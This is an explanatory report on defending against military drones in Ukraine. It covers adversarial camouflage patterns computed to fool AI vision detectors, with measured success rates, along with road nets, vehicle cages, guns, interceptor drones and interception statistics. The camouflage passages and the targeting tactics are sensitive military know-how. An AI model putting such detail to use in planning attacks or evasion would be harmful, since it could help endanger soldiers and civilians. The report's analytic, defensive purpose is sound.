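Woo and Lee did this for YOLOv3, a widely used detector, which they had retrained on aerial pictures of cars. They printed the pattern on a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and put it on the roofs of three cars, then filmed the cars from a height of about 40 metres on a side street and from a drone at 60 metres over a car park. On the side street, the detector's confidence fell to 20–29% of its normal level for parked cars and 29–34% for moving ones, so movement weakened the effect only a little. In the car park, it fell to 21–75%, depending on the car and the light.

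Strips laid on the ground around the car worked best in simulation, cutting the detector's confidence by 86% in edited photographs. Outdoors they cut it by only 57% in one test and 25% in another, probably because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint affect strips more than a sheet fixed to the car.

In the edited photographs, the computed roof pattern reduced the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, and a random pattern in the same place, used as a control, reduced it to 20%. Most of the drop came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar, so crude paint such as zebra stripes may achieve part of what a computed pattern does.

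The next problem is that an army rarely knows which detector the enemy uses. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns to hide people from drones and tested them in simulation on eight detectors. The table gives the share of people each detector missed.

| Detector tested | Pattern computed against Faster R-CNN | Pattern computed against YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 54% |
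| Mask R-CNN | 96% | 79% |
| FCOS | 96% | 68% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 58% |
| SSD | 78% | 57% |
| YOLOv8 | 66% | 67% |
| YOLOv9 | 56% | 14% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 25% |

Patterns designed to fool one detector often worked against others, but unpredictably. The one computed against YOLOv8 hid two people in three from YOLOv8 and one in seven from YOLOv9. These figures include people the detectors would have missed in ordinary clothes. Yan and colleagues then printed the YOLOv8 pattern on a shirt and trousers, filmed one wearer from a drone, and tested the footage against five detectors. They report that the pattern stayed effective as pose, angle and distance changed, but they don't break the result down by distance.

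*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) reports that its vehicle camouflage reduced the accuracy of DETR, a detector with a different internal design from the one used to make the pattern, by 68.3%. *ACTIVE* (2023) found that vehicle camouflage significantly reduced the accuracy of four detectors in outdoor tests, which used scale-model cars photographed with a phone from 5 to 12.5 metres.

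Distances are much longer in combat. Terminal guidance locks on at 300 metres to 1 km, and a recogniser has to find its target at least that far out. When a six-metre truck covers 16 pixels, a 1.2-metre sheet on it covers about three, too few to show a pattern. Broad stripes over the whole truck remain visible from farther away. A computed pattern with fine detail may start to work only when the drone is already steering at its target.

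### Does the software see through disguises?

CSIS reports that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, because it doesn't tire and can pick up small differences that people miss. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) ("Effect of AI drones on camouflage in the special military operation zone assessed") relays a similar claim from the Russian side, by a Telegram channel that says Russian drones can find vehicles under tree crowns.

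Neither claim comes with test results, and the same CSIS study calls decoys and camouflage one of the most pressing challenges for target recognition because they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both statements can be true if they apply to different disguises. Software may well spot a netted tank that a tired pilot overlooks, and still mistake a good inflatable for a real tank.

The most plausible advantage comes from the sensor. Skydio's X10D, an American reconnaissance drone in use in Ukraine, measures temperature differences that help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently. A cold inflatable decoy would fail that check, though its makers can add a heater. Testing the broader claim would require showing the same mixture of real vehicles and decoys to software and to trained pilots, then comparing their errors.

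### Retraining

Attackers can counter any disguise by adding pictures of it to the training set. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys expects a given paint scheme to work only briefly, but also says that a recogniser would need thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint. Changing the paint means repainting every truck, whereas developers can send one software update to many drones.

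The pace of retraining is uncertain. CSIS says Ukrainian engineers favour small models they can update quickly on new combat footage. It also describes Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft by sound. Zvook's team needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new drone. Gathering enough images of striped trucks may take longer if there are few of them, but developers can add stripes digitally to photographs they already have instead of waiting for real ones.

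They can also train software to look for the disguise itself. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) built 24 patterns to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses from overhead detectors. The patterns were on average 24% easier to detect than the vehicles beneath them. Woo and Lee suggest checking for odd patches on vehicles and for unusual changes in scores from one video frame to the next.

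Defenders do best when they know the enemy's recogniser and the enemy doesn't know their camouflage pattern. Ukraine encrypts its onboard software to prevent copying, which also makes it harder for Russia to compute patterns that fool it. The Russian computer that investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia attack was not encrypted, so Ukrainian engineers could in principle compute patterns that would fool its recogniser until Russia retrains it.

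### Stale pictures for navigation

Image-based navigation is harder to fool than a recogniser because it compares a whole stretch of ground with a stored picture, so hiding one building changes little. From 500 metres up, a camera with a 90-degree view takes in a strip 1 km wide. A defender would have to cover about a square kilometre with smoke as the drone passed, without knowing where its next checkpoint was. Missing one checkpoint also matters little if the next one works, because the drone drifts only slightly in between.

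Snow and shelling can make the stored pictures out of date over areas too large for any smoke generator to cover. An attacker can respond with recent satellite images or a separate set of winter pictures, but a thaw or new snowfall can make either wrong within days. Cities, where a defender would most like the pictures to be out of date, change least because most streets keep their layout even after heavy damage.

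### When the software picks the wrong object

A drone that misses a disguised target is still armed and may attack something else. In the earlier example of a search over a city district, about 85% of the recogniser's detections were wrong. If a disguise cuts the share of real targets the recogniser finds from 90% to 30%, the number of false detections stays at ten, but correct ones fall from 1.8 to 0.6, so about 94% of detections are wrong. Software that attacks whatever scores highest might then pass over a painted military truck that scores 0.3 and attack a civilian lorry that scores 0.6.

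If the attacker lowers the software's detection threshold to recover painted trucks, it will also pick up more civilian vehicles. Marijan warns that training too aggressively on a pattern could make software flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. According to CSIS, ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system trained on open-source data, already includes civilian cars and minivans among its target types. Soldiers do travel in such vehicles, but aerial images give the software little evidence of who is inside.

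A convincing decoy wastes the attacker's drone, but it also endangers anyone nearby. If a dummy launcher is placed beside a row of houses instead of in an empty field, the drone explodes near the people living there.

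## Do nets, cages and shelters stop drones?

A barrier physically obstructs the drone, so it works the same way whether a pilot or a program is steering. ArmyInform's *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026) describes Ukrainian soldiers stretching nets over a supply road partly because nets, unlike jammers, also protect trucks from fibre-optic drones.

### How a barrier works

Ideally, the net snags the propellers and the drone hangs with its charge unexploded, though somebody then has to clear a live explosive from above the road. If the charge goes off, it explodes at the net instead of against the vehicle. Fragments spread out as they fly, so the number hitting each square metre falls with the square of the distance, and at 4 metres it is a sixteenth of the number at 1 metre. This reduction may save a truck, but a single fragment can still kill a pedestrian under the same net.

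UNITED24 Media's *Russia builds anti-drone tunnel roads to shield troop advance in eastern Ukraine* cites Russian sources who claim that metal mesh tends to set a drone off at once, while fishing net can entangle it without an explosion.

Fine mesh stops smaller objects but collects more ice. Ukrainian crews first used fine netting, which collapsed under thick ice in the first hard frosts, Kabachynskyi reports in *The Last Thing Standing Between Civilians and Russian FPV Drones*. They switched to nets with much larger openings on sturdier supports. The openings still have to be smaller than the smallest FPV drone, and stopping dropped grenades takes finer mesh, because the type Russian drones drop most often is only 30 millimetres wide. Kherson uses three layers of net with different mesh sizes at its energy and gas sites, according to MOST, a local news outlet.

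Ukrainian soldiers tested nets for Kherson on a range by flying an FPV drone with a dummy one-kilogram charge into them and dropping munitions on them. The nets stopped both. Oleksandr Prokudin, head of the regional administration, told Odessa Journal that his staff also kept nets in freezers for a week before testing their strength, and looked for material that doesn't burn like ordinary netting. They chose three types, which other regions now also use.

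### How much road has Ukraine covered?

Ukraine's State Special Transport Service, the military body that builds most of the nets, covered 534 km of road in 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The State Special Transport Service set up more than 534 km*. Its total since April 2025 had passed 2,200 km by 16 November 2026, according to UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026) ("More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection installed on Ukraine's front-line roads"). The service had therefore covered roughly 1,670 km in 2026 by that date, or a little over 5 km a day.

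In February the defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, promised another 4,000 km of protected roads by the end of the year, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*. By mid-November the service had built about 42% of that. Officials also quote building speeds that their own totals don't support. The ministry gave a rate of 12 km a day for February, but the service added 125 km of nets that month, or about 4.5 km a day.

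Ukraine's government still supports the use of nets. *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a new strategy for defensive lines up to 2028 makes protected routes a national priority.

#### What a kilometre costs

Published costs differ by a factor of more than 50.

| Programme | Length | Budget | Cost per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, February 2026 | 4,000 km | 1.6 billion hryvnias | about $9,000 |
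| Kherson region's early plan | 264 km | 300 million hryvnias | about $27,000 |
| Kherson region, later figure | not given | not given | about $40,000 |
| Priority supply and evacuation routes, March 2026 | 600 km | 12.8 billion hryvnias | about $500,000 |

The lowest figure probably covers only part of the work, because the ministry described the money as additional funding for nets. According to MOST, a kilometre also needs drilling, posts, concrete, cables and fastenings. The $40,000 figure comes from a regional official cited in Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (2026). The highest comes from Deputy Prime Minister Oleksii Kuleba, in Myronyshena's *Ukraine plans anti-drone protection for 600 kilometers of front-line roads* (2026). Kuleba gave no breakdown, but a price 12 times Kherson's suggests the budget includes much heavier structures or other roadworks.

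#### Upkeep

Weather, fire, traffic accidents and drones all damage the nets. A soldier told MOST that installing a net is only half the job, because crews must repair it quickly after an explosion or shelling so that the next drone can't fly through the hole.

The ministry's repair figures vary a lot by month. In February, crews restored 55 km, about 8% of the netting that stood at the start of the month. In July they restored 16.5 km, or about 1%, according to *More safe kilometres* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). Winter weather is the most likely reason for the difference, though crews may also have left some summer damage unrepaired. At February's rate, they would have to rebuild the whole network in about a year.

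Crews putting up nets work within range of the drones the nets are meant to stop. ArmyInform describes crews who run for cover in the trees and then go back to work, protected by jammers and mobile gun teams. Russian attacks on road infrastructure killed nine workers and injured 14 in 2025, according to *Results of 2025* by Ukraine's State Agency for Restoration, though not all of them were putting up nets.

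As drones fly farther, more of each road needs netting. When they reached 25 km behind the front, a supply road needed about 25 km of net. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes Russian drones hitting traffic up to 100 km behind the front in January 2026. At $40,000 a kilometre, covering one road to that depth costs $4 million instead of $1 million. Russian drones lost range when Russia lost its Starlink access in February, but mesh networks have since restored much of it.

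### Do road nets reduce losses?

Most officials say nets, cages and shelters stop drones, but nobody seems to have published a measurement. In Meduza's *Lines of defense* (2025), a spokesperson for Ukraine's Support Forces says the number of successful attacks on netted routes "drops significantly". Prokudin went further in another MOST report and said no drone had ever flown through Kherson's net tunnels. By that account, some of the heavier Molniya drones had pierced nets over military targets but had fallen on the roadway before reaching the targets.

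Both officials are responsible for the nets they praise. Kabachynskyi saw scorch marks along the roads near Izium and reports that Russian forces burn openings in the netting to let FPV drones in. Soldiers told Kabachynskyi that the main rule under the nets is still to drive faster. Another soldier told MOST that the benefit of nets alone is very doubtful, and that they need to be combined with jammers, interceptors, gun crews and strikes on launch sites.

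Regional casualty figures can't isolate the effect of nets. *How Kherson Became a Live Testing Ground for Drone Defence* (Zabrisky, 2026) cites Kherson officials as saying that drones killed 130 civilians and injured 1,195 in the region in 2025, but large-scale netting there began only that year, and the number of drones was rising. A better test would compare vehicle losses per kilometre on netted and bare stretches of the same road, before and after the nets went up. A baseline exists for at least one road, the T0515 highway near Pokrovsk, where a Ukrainian serviceman said in July 2025 that Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects*.

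Figures from Kherson give a minimum for what nets cost per drone stopped. London Loves Business' *How Kherson is building a 200km sky shield against Russia's drone lab* (2026) estimates that Russia launched 58,000 drones at the region between January and April and that jammers and mobile gun crews stopped about 55,000. The remaining 3,000 amount to 15 for each of the roughly 200 km of nets. If nets had stopped all of them, a kilometre of netting that lasted a year would, at that rate, stop 45 drones at about $900 each. This is two and a half times the price of a $350 radio-controlled drone, but less than a third of the price of one with a 50 km spool of cable.

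The true cost must be higher, since many of the 3,000 hit something else. In April alone, drones destroyed at least 230 civilian vehicles in the region. But saving one loaded fuel truck and its driver could easily justify the cost of a kilometre of Kherson's netting.

### Cages on vehicles

Vehicles that leave a netted road need their own barrier. Statement's *Drones Rule the Battlefield* describes tanks, armoured vehicles and SUVs fitted with factory-made or improvised cages and chains, and heavy blankets hung over bunker entrances. A reporter for LBC, a British radio station, saw trucks, civilian vehicles and heavy armour moving towards the front under makeshift cages and welded plating.

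A cage keeps the explosion some tens of centimetres from the vehicle. This helps an unarmoured truck, because blast and fragments weaken quickly with distance. It helps a tank less reliably, because anti-tank charges pierce armour with a narrow jet of metal that can cross a short gap. Against these charges, a cage works best when it damages the drone before the charge can detonate properly.

Russian crews have gone furthest, building metal sheds around whole tanks since the spring of 2024. Soldiers on both sides call these vehicles turtle tanks. The shell can absorb several FPV hits, so these tanks usually lead an assault and clear a path for the vehicles behind them. But the crew sees little, and on many of them the turret can barely turn. Repeated hits in one place eventually open a hole, and a mine or a damaged track still stops the tank.

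Cages also make vehicles taller, which makes it harder to pass under road nets. Builders raised the net supports on a 42 km route in Dnipropetrovsk region to 7 metres so that large vehicles with jammers and cages could fit underneath, according to UNN's *In Dnipropetrovsk region, 42 km of road were equipped* (2026).

### Power plants, depots and aircraft

In January 2026 JIATF 401, a US military task force on drones, published *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure*, a three-page guide for local authorities. It recommends measures under the headings harden, obscure and perimeter. Hardening means installing obstacles such as nets or tensioned cables above entrances and power equipment, concrete walls or roofs around critical systems, and wire or fishing line in limited zones. The task force advises protecting selected points rather than trying to enclose a whole site. It expects even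 modest obstacles to deter cheap consumer drones or force their pilots to take more risks.

Some of the advice depends on a pilot being nearby. The task force expects most operators of commercial drones to stand one to three miles away, and recommends patrols that look for people with controllers or unusual antennas. These patrols can't find the operator of a drone that flies a preset route from hundreds of kilometres away. Nets and concrete, if strong enough, work whether or not a pilot is nearby.

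#### Heavy drones

Nets give weak protection against one-way attack drones. A Shahed weighs around 200 kg and flies at 185 km/h, so it carries over 600 times the kinetic energy of a 3 kg FPV drone at 60 km/h, and a fishing net will not hold it. DW's Connolly reports from the front-line town of Orikhiv that nets there can't stop heavy drones but often deflect small ones or slow them down.

Setting off the warhead early doesn't help much either. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the charge. If a net 3 metres from a transformer is far enough away to protect it from a one-kilogram charge, the net would have to be about 11 metres away to give the same protection against a Geran-4's 50 kg warhead, and more than 13 metres away for the 90 kg version. This calculation leaves out fragments, which travel farther.

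Stopping a heavy drone therefore takes concrete or steel. Prokudin told MOST that Kherson's authorities can't build such structures so close to the front, which leaves them with nets. Elsewhere, after a state audit of 18 billion hryvnias (about $400 million) for protecting Ukrainian energy sites, a critic quoted by 112.ua said that the work could have gone ahead but the spending was wasted.

#### Shelters for aircraft

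American generals had resisted hardening for years before the task force recommended it. In 2023 Kenneth Wilsbach, now chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that a 2,000-pound bomb goes straight through the roof of a hardened shelter (Trevithick 2026, *Hardened Structures, Nets For Drone Defense Front And Center*). James Hecker, then the commander of US air forces in Europe, argued that there were too many bases to protect more than a few.

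Wilsbach's objection holds for large bombs but is much weaker for small drones. A charge of about a kilogram will not go through a concrete roof that takes a 900 kg bomb to break. The 117 FPV drones of Operation Spiderweb attacked bombers parked in the open, and even light cover could have kept some of the drones from reaching them. An attacker who also has missiles can still destroy shelters, but has to use a missile on each one and may not know which are empty.

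The American position on physical defences has been shifting. Unexplained drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia for weeks in December 2023, and in 2024 the base asked companies about nets for its aircraft sunshades. Army engineers have since upgraded a modular overhead cover that troops can put up quickly. Brigadier General Matt Ross, the task force's director, told reporters that no system will stop every drone and that physical barriers are the last layer of defence.

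Going underground protects against more than any of these. *Ukraine builds 6-kilometer tunnel under Russia's drone kill zone* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian engineers have dug nearly 6 km of tunnel in Donetsk region to move troops, supplies and wounded soldiers. Neither a pilot nor a program can see into the tunnel, but people still have to come out at the ends.

### What does autonomy change?

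Terminal guidance does not help a drone get through a net, because the drone still flies into whatever hangs between it and the target. Software could defeat nets only by finding a way in or choosing a target without a net.

It is hard to find a way through a net with a small camera. For the 1,280-pixel camera in the earlier lock-on example, a 2-millimetre thread fills one pixel only from about 1.3 metres away, a distance a drone at 60 km/h covers in less than a tenth of a second. From farther off, the image shows posts and a pale haze, though a large burned opening might stand out. A pilot with a good video link can slow down, look for the opening and try again. The self-guided drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July couldn't get round a building. There is no public evidence of software steering a drone through a gap in a net, although Zabrisky reports that both sides use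 AI-assisted and swarming drones.

Choosing uncovered targets is much easier, and drones might do it without anyone planning it. A truck under mesh will often get a lower recognition score than one in the open, so drones with autonomous target selection would tend to attack vehicles on uncovered roads, including roads where most of the traffic is civilian. Nets would still save the vehicles under them, but total losses would fall by less because some drones would hit other vehicles instead.

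People already choose targets this way. The best-documented case is Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines in the occupied south. ACLED's *Ukraine's drone campaign is dismantling Russia's military supply network* (2026) counts 361 attacks along the main highway and its crossings in the first half of the year, nine in ten of them by drone. When Russia closed the highway to military traffic and moved to secondary roads, Ukraine struck bridges on the bypasses. When Russia built pontoon crossings, Ukraine attacked them within days. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026) reports that some of the drones, including the $5,000 Hornet, had AI-assisted targeting, but ACLED describes planners redirecting attacks as the traffic moved. Russia responded with detours and escorts rather than nets, so the campaign shows how quickly attackers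 switch targets but not how they respond to netting.

Russian crews near Kostiantynivka also land fibre-optic drones beside supply roads and leave them there until a vehicle approaches. A canopy can't stop a drone that is already on the ground beneath it, though side nets may keep the drone from getting in. Software could also watch for vehicles, but so far the reports describe people doing it.

### Covering everything or covering a few points

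Netting is cheap by area. A tunnel over an 8-metre road with 5-metre sides takes about 18,000 square metres of net per kilometre, so Kherson's $40,000 per kilometre works out at a little over $2 per square metre, including posts. At that rate, three layers over a substation 200 metres square would cost roughly $270,000. The real price would be higher because wide spans need taller and stronger supports, but a large transformer costs millions, so covering a whole site against small drones can make sense.

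Four transformers, each on a plot 10 metres square, take up 1% of that substation's area, so the owner can afford to put concrete roofs over them, though the lines and switches around them stay exposed. The American guide advises hardening selected points for this reason. The approach suits equipment that is slow to replace. Cheaper parts that crews can swap within days don't need the same protection.

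Netting part of a road may do little to protect vehicles, because they travel the whole route and drones can wait wherever the net stops. Suppose nets cover 80% of a road and every attack moves to the remaining 20%. Vehicles then spend a fifth as long in the open but face five times as many drones per kilometre there, so losses hardly change. In practice, some drones will fail to find the gaps, and defenders can concentrate jammers and gun crews there. A limited amount of netting is most useful where it covers a whole route between two safe places, or where the uncovered part is short enough to guard.

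Cities are the hardest to cover with nets. Michigan Public's *Ukraine strings nets over cities* (2026) reports that the town of Izium hangs nets over all its streets, but Izium is small. Euromaidan Press cites Oleksandr Tolokonnikov, deputy head of the Kherson regional administration, as saying that nobody can net the whole city of Kherson quickly. Officials and the military have instead picked 27 sections of road in the region for net tunnels.

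## Can guns and interceptor drones bring drones down cheaply enough?

A net protects only what is underneath it. To protect anything else, a defender has to destroy the drone in the air with bullets, shells, interceptor drones or missiles. These weapons work on self-guided drones as well as piloted ones, but the crew often has a minute or less to find the drone, aim and hit it.

### Rifles and shotguns

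A rifle bullet takes about 0.4 seconds to travel 300 metres. An FPV drone crossing the shooter's view at 60 km/h moves nearly 7 metres in that time, more than 20 times its own width, so the shooter has to aim that far ahead of it. This explains why a soldier told Molloy that such a shot was nearly impossible. At 50 metres, the shooter needs to aim only about a metre ahead.

A shotgun makes close shots easier because its pellets spread into a pattern roughly a metre wide at 40 metres, which covers small aiming errors. Much farther out, the pellets are so spread out that a drone can pass between them. Ukrainian soldiers also carry rifle cartridges whose bullet splits into several pieces in flight. These give an ordinary rifle some of the same effect out to about 50 metres, so the soldier doesn't need a second gun.

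At 60 km/h a drone covers the last 40 metres in 2.4 seconds, which leaves time for one or two shots. The soldier under attack has the simplest shot, because the drone is flying almost straight at the gun. But a hit at that range can set off the charge close enough to wound the shooter.

Early warning matters as much as marksmanship. Radio detectors don't pick up fibre-optic drones, for example, so a soldier may first hear one at 200 metres, which leaves 12 seconds to respond. Nobody seems to have published a hit rate for rifles or shotguns against FPV drones. The figures from Kherson combine the results of gun crews and jammers, so they don't show how effective the guns were.

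Electronic sights help a little. Casey (2025), a US Army major, describes one in *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* that controls when a rifle fires, to improve the chance of a hit. Casey finds it useful mainly against single drones or small groups that are nearly stationary, and it can't extend the rifle's range.

### Guns on vehicles

A heavy machine gun reaches farther than a rifle, but a person still has to aim it. Many American military vehicles carry one on a remote-controlled mount with day and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder. Casey thinks even a highly skilled gunner would struggle against dozens of drones flying independently at 10 to 50 miles per hour. Several gunners can fire more bullets, but they lose time agreeing on who shoots at which drone. Sending a digital report of a single drone takes minutes.

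Casey proposes letting software find the drones, share their positions among vehicles and aim the guns, while a soldier supervises and can intervene. The software would use the cameras already on the gun mounts, because radar reveals its position to the enemy. Casey also wants machine-gun rounds that burst in front of the drone. The US Army has no such rounds in .50 calibre. The article reports no trials of the proposed system.

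Larger guns already have some of these features. Germany has supplied Ukraine with the Gepard, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and twin 35 mm guns. Since 2023 it has also supplied Skynex, whose shells scatter pellets in a drone's path. Both have a range of about 4 km, but Ukraine has too few to cover more than selected places.

Mobile fire groups cover more ground. These truck crews carry 12.7 to 14.5 mm machine guns and shoulder-fired missiles. According to Terzi and Khomovska, they hunted the early Shaheds mostly at night, with thermal sights and searchlights, and often found them by sound. By autumn 2022, dozens of these groups had clearly improved Ukraine's defences.

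Listening for drones gives crews much less warning of jet-powered ones. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so the sound a Shahed makes 3.6 km away reaches a crew about a minute before the drone does. A jet-powered drone flying at 600 km/h, about half the speed of sound, would arrive only 11 seconds after its sound from the same distance. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that faster drones have cut crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

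### How an interceptor drone catches its target

The crew first needs to know where the drone is. Radar gives the best track, but Ukraine also uses cheaper sources. According to Terzi and Khomovska, its microphone network, Sky Fortress, has more than 14,000 sensors costing roughly $400 to $1,000 each, or $6 million to $14 million in all, the price of two to five Patriot missiles. Civilians can also report drones they see or hear through a phone app called ePPO. Its software takes two to four seconds to turn a cluster of reports into a position and a direction for air defence crews.

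The crew drives to a firing position if necessary and launches the interceptor. The pilot steers it towards the drone's reported position until the drone appears on the interceptor's camera, then rams the drone or detonates the interceptor beside it. On some models, software takes over for the last few seconds.

Most chases end with the interceptor behind its target, so its speed advantage determines how long they last. A P1-SUN flying at 350 km/h gains on a Shahed at 165 km/h. Closing a 5 km gap takes 1.8 minutes and nearly 11 km of flight. Closing a 10 km gap takes 21 km of flight, which is about as far as a small interceptor can go, according to Terzi and Khomovska's figures. A faster interceptor can also turn back and try again after a miss.

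### Prices, production and hit rates

Terzi and Khomovska estimate that Ukrainian interceptors cost about $3,000 to $5,000. The Sting sells for less, at about $2,500, while the American Merops costs about $14,500. Terzi and Khomovska also report that President Zelensky put the success rate in January 2026 at up to 90% for some models, 40% to 50% for others and about 70% overall. It isn't clear whether these figures count every launch or only interceptors that reached their target.

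Interceptors that cost $3,000 each and succeed 40% of the time cost $7,500 per kill, so even a Merops that never missed would cost more per kill. But crews told Terzi and Khomovska that Merops flies more steadily at high speed and depends less on the pilot's skill, though bad weather and jamming still affect it and bringing down one drone can take several launches. The higher price may be worth paying when skilled pilots are scarce or there is time for only one attempt.

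Three sources suggest how many long-range drones the interceptors destroy:

- The official share of about 70% that Butterworth-Hayes gives for interceptors would have been about 4,000 drones in March 2026. Mobile gun crews accounted for whatever electronic warfare didn't, somewhere between 5% and 22%.
- *A war of drones* says interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types by May. That fits the first estimate only if 3,500 is one month's total.
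- The manufacturer General Cherry says its Bullet interceptor destroyed 1,200 Shaheds in a month, according to Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026). It also says that the Bullet's share among anti-Shahed interceptors rose from about 15% in September to 37% in November. If that means a share of kills, all models together destroyed about 3,300.

A monthly total of 3,000 to 4,000 therefore seems plausible, though every figure comes from the government or a manufacturer.

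Production is much higher than that. Terzi and Khomovska cite a Forbes report that Ukraine was making about 45,000 interceptors a month in January, more than ten for each long-range drone that interceptors destroyed in a month. Misses can't explain the whole difference if the published success rates are roughly right. Many interceptors must go to other targets, such as reconnaissance drones, or to training and stock, and crews probably lose some before a chase begins. If all of them had been used against Shaheds, each kill would have cost about as much as a Shahed.

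### Why jet drones are harder to catch

A 350 km/h interceptor can get in front of a 500 km/h Geran-4 if the crew launches soon enough, but it can't catch one from behind. For a drone that radar detects 15 km away, the table shows how far to one side of the launch point the interceptor can get before the drone draws level, ignoring climb time.

| Attacking drone | Time to cover 15 km | Reach if launch takes one minute | Reach if launch takes half a minute |
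|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, 185 km/h | 4.9 minutes | 20 km (full range) | 20 km (full range) |
| Geran-4, 500 km/h | 1.8 minutes | 4.7 km | 7.6 km |
| Geran-5, 600 km/h | 1.5 minutes | 2.9 km | 5.8 km |
| A future jet, 900 km/h | 1 minute | None | 2.9 km |

An interceptor that aims ahead of the drone on its route has somewhat more reach. Covering the same width of front against the Geran-4 still takes about four times as many crews. Launching half a minute sooner extends the reach as much as making the interceptor 60% faster.

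The final approach to a Geran-4 is also harder. When an interceptor chases a Shahed from behind, its pilot has 11 seconds between seeing the drone at 500 metres and hitting it. When a Geran-4 crosses in front of the interceptor, the two close at about 610 km/h, which leaves the pilot three seconds. An interceptor slower than the Geran-4 can't try again if it misses.

These limits help explain why interceptors that eight Ukrainian firms called ready for jets last winter were not ready in combat, as Mukhina's *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (2026) describes. Vivdych's *Russia's jet drones fly near 600 km/h now* (2026) adds that when an interceptor and its target fly at the same speed, the pilot can barely tell them apart. Ukraine is building simulators for the 900 km/h drones it expects next.

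Newer interceptors are faster. The Sting S, a successor to the Sting, had shot down its first jet-powered drones by September and was moving towards mass production, Katola reports. General Cherry has worked with another company, STRIX, on a Bullet with an afterburner. The British company Cambridge Aerospace claims 700 km/h for its Skyhammer, according to Butterworth-Hayes. Early launch would still matter, because an interceptor at that speed is only 100 km/h faster than a Geran-5 and would need three minutes and 35 km of flight to close a 5 km gap from behind.

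### Interception rates from spring to December 2026

According to Ukraine's official figures, defences stopped 90% of drones in March 2026, though Butterworth-Hayes notes that other sources put the share nearer 80%. Of that month's 6,462 drones, about 630 would have got past at the first rate and nearly 1,300 at the second. Counting decoys also makes the defences look more effective. Anokhin's hit rate for December 2025 is 17% for all drones, but 28% for armed drones alone.

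By late spring, Ukraine's defence seemed to be gaining. According to *A war of drones*, Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week of May, and then its launches fell noticeably. The jets arrived in large numbers that summer, and the article blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for not preparing for them. In early October, Mukhina's *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (2026) reported that jets were getting past nearly half of the country's defences.

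Ukrainian officials have since reported a steady recovery. The table combines four sets of their figures.

| Period | Jets launched per week | Share stopped | Jets not stopped per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | about 735 | 55% | about 330 |
| October | about 885 | 66% | about 300 |
| 22–28 November | about 1,110 | 77% | 255 |
| Week to 5 December | about 1,125 | 80% | about 225 |

The September row uses a statement by Zelensky, reported in Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) on the 27th, so it divides the month's 2,730 launches by 26 days. For October, the Armed Forces of Ukraine gave rates of 66% for jets and 89% for propeller Shaheds, with 4,859 of 6,473 drones destroyed overall. These figures imply that about 3,900 of the drones were jets. The November row uses Vivdych's count. The last row combines the 80% rate that the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi,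 gave on 6 December with the count of more than 900 jets stopped in Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026) ("Defence forces neutralised over 900 jet-powered Shaheds in a week").

The share of jet-powered drones stopped rose by 25 percentage points to 80%, but the number that got through fell by only about a third because Russia launched 50% more. Drapatyi called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia may not slow down, as Zelensky says its internal documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

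Interception rates in single raids vary widely around these averages. On 30 September, when the monthly rate was still around 55%, Ukraine reported stopping 84% of the jets in one daytime attack, or 146 drones (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*, 2026). Daylight may have helped pilots and gunners who have to see their target. At the end of October, Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (2026) also reported a rate of 80% for some attacks.

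The people reporting these successes also have reasons to claim them. Units earn points for their results and can spend them on new equipment, and The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine now offers fivefold points for downing a jet-powered drone. Drapatyi told reporters that Ukraine stops 95% to 100% of propeller Shaheds, depending on the weather, which is higher than the official figures of 89% for October and 91% for late November. The trend in the jet figures is more believable than any single figure, since several offices report it and it covers ten weeks, but any bias in how crews claim kills would affect all of the figures.

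### Where missiles are still necessary

Aircraft and their missiles accounted for much of that recovery. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jets Ukraine destroys. If the F-16s stopped flying and other weapons shot down no more jets than they do now, the share of jets stopped would fall from 80% to 48%.

The fighters depend on imports. Shooting down 40% of 900 jets a week would take 360 air-to-air missiles at one missile each. Pilots can sometimes use the aircraft's gun or cheaper guided rockets, so the real number is probably lower, but Drapatyi said that both the F-16s and Ukraine's MiGs are short of missiles. Ukraine's reliance on American satellite services is another weak point, and Euronews reported October's restrictions on them just as some units were claiming 80% success against jets.

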